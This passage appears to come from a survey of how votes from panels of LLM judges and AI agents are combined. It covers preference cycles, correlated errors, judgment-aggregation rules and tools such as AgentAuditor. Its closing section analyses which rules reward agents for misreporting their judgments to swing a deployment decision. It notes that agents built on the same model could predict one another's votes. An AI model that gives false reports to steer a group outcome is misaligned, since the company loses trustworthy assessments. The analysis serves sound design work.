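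*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found patterns of this kind in seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in pairs on each of four subjects: city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. If a model had a single ranking with random noise added, it would prefer the highest-ranked of three items to the lowest at least as reliably as it preferred the highest to the middle one or the middle one to the lowest. In nearly every case, the models violated this condition by more than noise would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

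A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and subject, the fitted mixture put almost all its weight on one ranking. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models choose as if they had several rankings. Other explanations are possible, such as a single judge that counts criteria, as in the example above.

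How often cycles appear depends heavily on how researchers look for them. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, compare summaries by eight systems for each of 30 documents. When the models judged how coherent the writing was, between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent of triples of summaries formed a cycle. Yet a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle, because each document's eight summaries make 56 triples, any of which can form one. Removing the cycles by reversing as few preferences as possible didn't consistently bring the models' rankings closer to people's.

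In contrast, Brocai and Becker (2026) found in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that 0.0 per cent of triples were cyclic for all six of their judges, which were small models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 3 12B. The judges compared school texts and student essays. They saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie, which probably removed many cycles. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were triples where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This can be reasonable if the judge can't detect either small difference alone but can detect the two combined.

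Brocai and Becker also found that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22 per cent of pairs of school texts when the order changed, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two models' overall rankings agreed about equally well with the teachers' (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Most reversals involved texts of similar quality, where a mistake hardly affects the ranking. Research reviewed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) likewise found more cycles among items of similar quality.

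*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) found far more cycles when consistent judgments were combined. The study used published scores that ten AI judges had given to 63 systems' answers. Each test used one judge, five questions and seven systems of similar ability. The majority winner in each pair of systems was the one with the better score on more questions. Each question acted like a consistent voter, because scores on a single question can't form a cycle, but the majorities over five questions formed a cycle in 34.7 per cent of 3,600 tests. The rate is high partly because the systems were well matched and because seven systems make 35 triples.

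These results don't show how often majorities of different judges form cycles, because each test used only one judge's scores. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of pairwise judging, which also relied on single judges. A company that ran a knockout tournament among outputs would not notice a cycle, because the tournament would still produce a winner.

### How many votes a panel is worth

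Most of the calculations for panels assume independent judges, but real AI judges are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

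Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. A formula from survey research then gives the number of *effective votes*, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. If their errors are uncorrelated, k judges count as k independent votes, and if they all make the same errors, they count as one. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

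To find out what this meant for accuracy, Kohli simulated panels whose judges made the same kinds of errors as the real ones, but independently. The simulation allowed for the fact that some items were harder than others, as measured by how much people disagreed about them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
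|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because a company can't know which judge is best without the correct answers. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible readings, because the comparison treats people's most common answer as correct even where they were closely divided. But the judges' errors were just as correlated on the last task, which had fixed correct answers.

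Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the seven remaining judges were worth 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the full panel's worth from 2.18 independent votes to 1.94.

Judges can also share a preference for certain models' work. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 comparisons from four families of open-weight models. Each family favoured its own outputs by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points relative to the other judges. Changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

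### What weighting recovers

A panel could give some judges more weight than others. Kohli first weighted judges by their accuracy on items with known answers, which raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent on the main set and made no difference on the other three tasks. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, lowered accuracy to 70.7 per cent on the main set. Its largest gain was on the explanation task, where accuracy rose from 88.7 to 89.5 per cent, closing about a tenth of the gap to the simulated independent panel.

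Kohli also tried weights that discount judges whose errors are correlated. These weights closed a fifth of the gap on the task of choosing the better answer but lowered accuracy on the explanation task by 2.5 points. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation.

That conclusion fits the methods Kohli tried, but is too strong as a general claim. Both accuracy weighting and the Dawid–Skene method assume that judges err independently given the right answer, so they count repeated evidence as new evidence. Suppose an output is as likely to be good as bad, and three judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time all approve it. The odds that it is good are 4³ = 64 to 1 if the judges err independently, but only 4 to 1 if they are copies of one another.

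*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that the pattern of agreement among judges can be informative even when no single vote is. In its extreme case, every judge approves half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones, but the judges tend to vote together, for or against, only when the output is good. As the panel grows, a rule that uses the size of the majority becomes almost perfect, while a rule that treats the judges as independent does no better than guessing. Real judges are unlikely to behave like this, but a method that models their dependence did better than the standard methods on three real tasks involving relevance, toxicity and summaries.

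Choosing the members more carefully may help too. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with 32 judges on the two sets of sentence pairs and the explanation task. By Kohli's formula, the judges were still worth only about two votes. But for estimating how people's answers divide between the options, they were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

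Li and colleagues then started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members, using the correct answers to choose the replacements. The best replacements raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the errors more varied. The judges removed were among the six most accurate, and the new ones ranked between 15th and 32nd, so a weaker judge with different faults can help a panel more than another strong one.

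### Coherent panels that are no more reliable

As the earlier example of reviewers copying a shared set of answers showed, shared errors reduce contradictions because they make judges vote alike. The next table applies that example to the summary, with shared answers that are also right about each criterion 70 per cent of the time. No judge becomes more or less accurate, but a panel that votes on criteria does:

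| | Never copy | Copy half the time | Always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory majorities when both criteria hold | 13.0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Approves when both hold | 61.5% | 55.2% | 49.0% |
| Approves when one fails | 16.9% | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Approves when both fail | 4.7% | 6.8% | 9.0% |

As copying increases, contradictions disappear, but the panel approves fewer good summaries and more bad ones. Copying half the time gives any two judges' errors a correlation of 0.25, which is lower than Kohli measured. Copying also removes cycles, because copies of a judge with a consistent ranking never produce one, even if the ranking is wrong.

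List noted that contradictions also disappear when each judge on a panel is either right about both criteria or wrong about both. If the judges are independent of one another and right 70 per cent of the time, the panel would approve 78.4 per cent of faultless summaries, which is an improvement. But it would also approve 21.6 per cent of summaries that fail both criteria, compared with 4.7 per cent when the judgments are separate.

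A low rate of contradictions can mean that the judges are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. On Kohli's main set, the panel was right 90.9 per cent of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1 per cent of the time when it was divided. But the panel was wrong on 9.1 per cent of the unanimous items, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on only about 0.02 per cent. A company would therefore need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the divided ones.

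## Ways to restore coherence and what each costs

A company that gets contradictory majorities can change the rule that combines the votes. Any rule that always avoids contradictions on an agenda like the reviewers' must give up universal domain, completeness, anonymity or systematicity, by List and Pettit's theorem. Relying on the reviewers to fall in order from strict to lenient gives up universal domain. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity because it treats r differently from p and q.

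### Accepting only what a large majority supports

A *minimal contradiction* is a set of judgments that can't all hold, although any smaller part of it can. The largest one on the reviewers' agenda is {p, q, not-r}, which has three members. If the largest one on an agenda has k members, a group can avoid every contradiction by accepting only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept:

1. If more than (k − 1)/k of the members accept a judgment, fewer than 1/k of them reject it.
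2. A minimal contradiction contains at most k judgments. If the group accepted all of them, the members who reject at least one would make up less than k × 1/k of the group, which is less than the whole group.
3. At least one member would then accept every judgment in the contradiction, which no coherent member does.

A lower threshold can let a contradiction through. If the group splits into k equal camps, and each camp rejects a different one of the k contradictory judgments and accepts the rest, every judgment has the support of exactly (k − 1)/k of the members. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calculates that for a group of 30 with an agenda like the reviewers', a threshold of 21 votes guarantees consistency but 20 does not.

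The threshold depends on k, so a long agenda doesn't always need a high threshold. For a hundred rules of the form "never A without B", k is 2 and a simple majority is enough. But if the company deploys a change exactly when ten conditions hold, those conditions and "do not deploy" form a contradiction with 11 members. The threshold must then exceed ten elevenths, so any panel of up to 11 reviewers has to be unanimous. A developer who adds one question may have to raise the threshold for every question. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) leaves threshold rules out of its comparison for this reason.

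The company gives up completeness, which is part of collective rationality. With three reviewers, more than two thirds means all three must agree. No answer in the original table has three votes, so the company would reach no verdict on authorisation, reversibility or deployment.

Setting different thresholds for different answers can leave fewer questions undecided. Dietrich and List (2007) prove in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* that a group of n members is always consistent if and only if, for every minimal contradiction, the thresholds for its judgments add up to more than n × (number of judgments − 1) votes. For {p, q, not-r} and three reviewers, the sum must be at least 7. The company could therefore require two votes each for p, q and r, and three for not-r. It would then record the change as authorised and reversible, and leave only deployment undecided.

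A release program still has to handle an undecided change. If it blocks the change by default, the company refuses a change it has found authorised and reversible, as it would have under the original majorities. The record no longer contains a contradiction, but blocking the change still conflicts with the policy.

### Choosing the closest coherent answer

A *distance-based rule* considers only coherent judgment sets and picks the one that differs least from the members' votes. (Kotawala's projection applies a similar idea to probabilities.) The usual measure is the Hamming distance, which is the number of questions on which two judgment sets give different answers. For each candidate, the program adds up the distances to all the members:

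| Candidate (p, q, r) | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority answers (yes, yes, no) would have a total of only 3, but they are excluded because they violate the policy. The three reviewers' own judgment sets tie for first, so the rule doesn't determine whether to deploy.

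The company therefore needs a way to break ties. If it always favours Reviewer 1, it gives up anonymity as well. If it favours blocking, it still has to choose between two reasons, because Reviewer 2 thinks the change is irreversible and Reviewer 3 thinks it is unauthorised. It could also count a disagreement about deployment twice, which gives totals of 6, 5, 5 and 6. That decides in favour of blocking but leaves the two reasons tied. Slavkovik calls it highly arguable whether the Hamming distance is the best measure, since it gives every question the same weight even when some are linked to many others.

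With more reviewers, the rule can reach a clear result. Suppose three of seven reviewers accept all three propositions and the other four oppose deployment, two because they think the change is irreversible and two because they think it is unauthorised. Accepting all three propositions has a total distance of 8 and the next best candidate has 10, so the company deploys the change even though four of the seven reviewers oppose it. If instead all four opponents think the change is unauthorised but reversible, their judgment set has a total distance of 6, compared with 8 for accepting all three propositions, and the company blocks the change.

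The votes on r are the same in both cases, so the rule violates independence. This may be an advantage given Mongin's objection to independence, since the opponents win only when they share a reason. The rule also keeps the majority verdicts whenever they are coherent, because no other judgment set has a smaller total. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* finds that it performs well compared with other coherent rules.

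The result can be strange if the program measures distances to the majority verdicts instead of to each member's votes. Suppose 21 agents investigate an outage, in a case with the same structure as one of Endriss's examples. They agree that a disk fault, two network faults together, or three software faults together would explain the outage, and that they should close the case if and only if they have an explanation. One agent finds only the disk fault, ten find only the two network faults, and ten find only the three software faults.

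A majority of the agents rejects each fault, yet all of them agree that the outage has an explanation and that the case should close. The coherent answer nearest to those verdicts adds the disk fault, which only one agent believes in. Measured by total distance from the agents' own judgments, the network faults are the closest at 53, followed by the software faults at 54 and the disk fault at 70.

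Finding the closest coherent answer can also take a lot of computation. Three reviewers and one policy give four candidates, but 30 questions can give more than a billion. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that the problem is complete for a class called "parallel access to NP". NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find, such as satisfying a long list of constraints. A computer could solve problems in the larger class quickly if it could send many NP questions at once to a machine that answered them all instantly. Finding the closest coherent answer is therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP. A program can apply a threshold rule or the premise-based procedure quickly.

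*Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) lists similar hardness results for other coherent rules and looks for restricted types of constraint that would make the task easier. All these results concern the worst case. For a policy with a handful of conditions, a program can check every candidate.

### Choosing among complete outputs

The company can also pick the complete review that the most reviewers submitted. This is a distance-based rule with a cruder measure: two judgment sets are 0 apart if they are identical and 1 apart otherwise. It also gives up independence, since the result on r depends on the complete reviews. In the running example, the result is another three-way tie because each reviewer submitted a different review. Long outputs such as reports or programs almost never match exactly, so in practice the company has to draw lots or have someone choose.

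The chosen output is always one member's output, so it satisfies every constraint that all the members' outputs satisfy, even one that nobody has written down. By contrast, a program that applies binding decisions or the Hamming rule needs a list of the constraints.

A group that adopts one member's complete set of judgments can't combine what different members get right. In List and Pettit's example of the safety device, each of the three employees rejects a different premise. If all three premises are true, the majority is right about every premise, but each employee is wrong about one of them and therefore wrong about buying the device. Voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion would give the right answer, while adopting any one employee's judgments would not.

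### Comparing reasoning where it diverges

A selector that reads several long solutions from start to finish may miss the step that matters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, present a system called AgentAuditor that compares solutions only where they diverge:

1. The program cuts each agent's written reasoning into steps.
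2. It arranges the steps in a tree. Agents share a path as long as their steps have nearly the same meaning, and the tree branches where they differ.
3. At each branching point, an auditor model reads the shared reasoning so far and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the best support.
4. The program follows that branch to the next branching point and repeats step 3 until it reaches a final answer. It can also keep several branches open in case the auditor makes an early mistake.

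Suppose the three reviewers each settle authorisation first and reversibility second. Reviewers 1 and 2 agree on authorisation, so they share the first step in the tree, while Reviewer 3 is on a separate branch. If the auditor finds the change authorised, it then chooses between Reviewers 1 and 2 on reversibility. Every path ends at some reviewer's complete judgment set, so the result is coherent as long as the program merges only steps that mean the same thing.

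AgentAuditor therefore compares the agents piece by piece but still returns one agent's solution, so it has the same drawback as other ways of choosing among complete outputs. For example, if the change is both unauthorised and irreversible, a perfect auditor will follow Reviewer 3 at the first step, but the only review left on that branch wrongly calls the change reversible.

Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor with models of three to eight billion parameters. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, it raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points on average compared with majority voting. An ordinary judge that read the whole solutions did slightly worse than voting in three of the four systems. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, depending on whether the majority was right:

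| Method | Majority right | Only a minority right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 |
| Judge reading whole solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 |
| Model solving the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 |

AgentAuditor gets wrong about 3% of the problems that the majority gets right, and solves about 65% of those that only a minority gets right. It therefore beats voting if there is at least one problem that only a minority gets right for every 24 that the majority gets right. The ordinary judge would beat voting only if the first type were about one and a half times as common as the second.

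These figures also help explain why the gains shrink as models improve. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a three-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose majority answers were already right more than 92 per cent of the time. Current models are much stronger than either, so any large gains today would have to come from harder problems.

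The auditing itself uses fewer tokens than the ordinary judge, 973 per problem compared with 1,762. But Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor not to favour a branch just because many agents supported it, so the main comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the tree. They measured correct answers rather than coherence, and they note that the method can't help when no agent has found the right solution.

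### Giving one agent the last word

One agent can also read the others' answers and write the final one. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses this design, prompting a representative agent to turn its peers' responses into "a single, coherent conclusion". The design gives up anonymity, since the result can depend on which agent writes the final answer. If the reviewers keep their original views, the change goes live when Reviewer 1 writes it and stays blocked when either of the others does.

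Coherence now depends entirely on the final agent, and the prompt doesn't guarantee it. An agent that reads three reviews might tally the answers to each question and report an incoherent yes, yes and no. A developer who has tested the agent only on its own work doesn't know how it will handle conflicting answers from others, so the tests should include sets of answers like the reviewers'.

Using a single judge instead of a panel can lose very little accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten panels of three from its five best small judge models. The panels' majority votes were right 88.8 to 89.6 per cent of the time, and the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the judges shared most of their errors. Every debate arrangement scored 0.7 to 3.3 points below its strongest member alone.

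A company that knew which judge was best would therefore have lost almost nothing by relying on it. But a poor choice of judge can introduce many errors. In the GSM8K test, the model that solved each problem again got wrong 23 per cent of the problems that the majority had right.

### Which rules reward misreporting

Some of these rules give members a reason to misreport their judgments. Averaging does too, as Dietrich and List point out in their 2026 paper. In the GDP example, Expert 2 believes the country will have 39 million workers, but the average estimate is 30 million. Expert 2 could raise the average to 39 million by reporting 66 million and adjusting their other figures to match. The median would stay at 26 million whether Expert 2 reported 39, 66 or 600 million.

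Dietrich and List work out exactly which rules no member can manipulate. Besides independence, such a rule needs two properties. If a member's estimate moves closer to the group's, the group's estimate stays where it is. And if a member who agrees with the group changes its estimate, the group's estimate moves no further in that direction than the member's does. Medians have both properties, as do other fixed positions in the ranking, such as the second-highest estimate. These medians are taken question by question, so for yes-or-no questions they amount to majority voting. (Confusingly, some papers use "median rule" for the distance-based rule with the Hamming distance.)

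The median has a similar advantage when agents give ranges, such as "two to five hours of downtime". *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves that, with an odd number of agents, only a median rule meets three conditions: it treats agents equally, gives none of them a reason to misreport, and never picks a range when another would suit some agents better and none worse. With an even number, no rule meets all three.

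But medians can be incoherent, as the GDP example showed. To get coherence without rewarding misreporting, a company has to give up something else. Threshold rules achieve both but leave some questions undecided. They don't reward misreporting because, as Dietrich and List show in their 2007 paper, no one can manipulate a rule that is independent and under which extra support never hurts a proposition. Always following one fixed agent works too, provided that agent ignores the others. Drawing lots among complete outputs also works, since an agent's report matters only if it is drawn, and then an honest report serves that agent best.

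Picking the most common complete output can reward misreporting. Suppose two of five reviewers find the change both authorised and reversible, two find it authorised but irreversible, and the fifth finds it reversible but unauthorised. The fifth reviewer's own judgment set can't win, but this reviewer can break the tie by submitting the second pair's set instead, which ensures that the company blocks the change.

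The distance-based rule has the same weakness. In the earlier case of seven reviewers, the company deployed the change because the four opponents split evenly over the reason. Suppose one of the two who think the change is authorised but irreversible falsely reports that it is reversible but unauthorised. That judgment set then ties with accepting everything, each at a total distance of 8. If the company breaks ties by blocking, the false report prevents the deployment.

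Such opportunities may be hard to find in large problems. De Haan (2016), in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, proves that finding a useful false report under this rule is in general even harder than computing the result, as is choosing which members to bribe or which questions to add or remove. De Haan warns that these are worst-case results, so they offer little protection to a small panel. With three questions and one policy, an agent that can guess the other votes has only four possible reports to try.

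Dietrich and List note that whether members exploit such openings also depends on how much they know about one another's judgments. A company can limit what the agents know by collecting every vote before it reveals any. This may not be enough if the agents run on the same model, because each could predict the others' votes by considering how it would vote itself.
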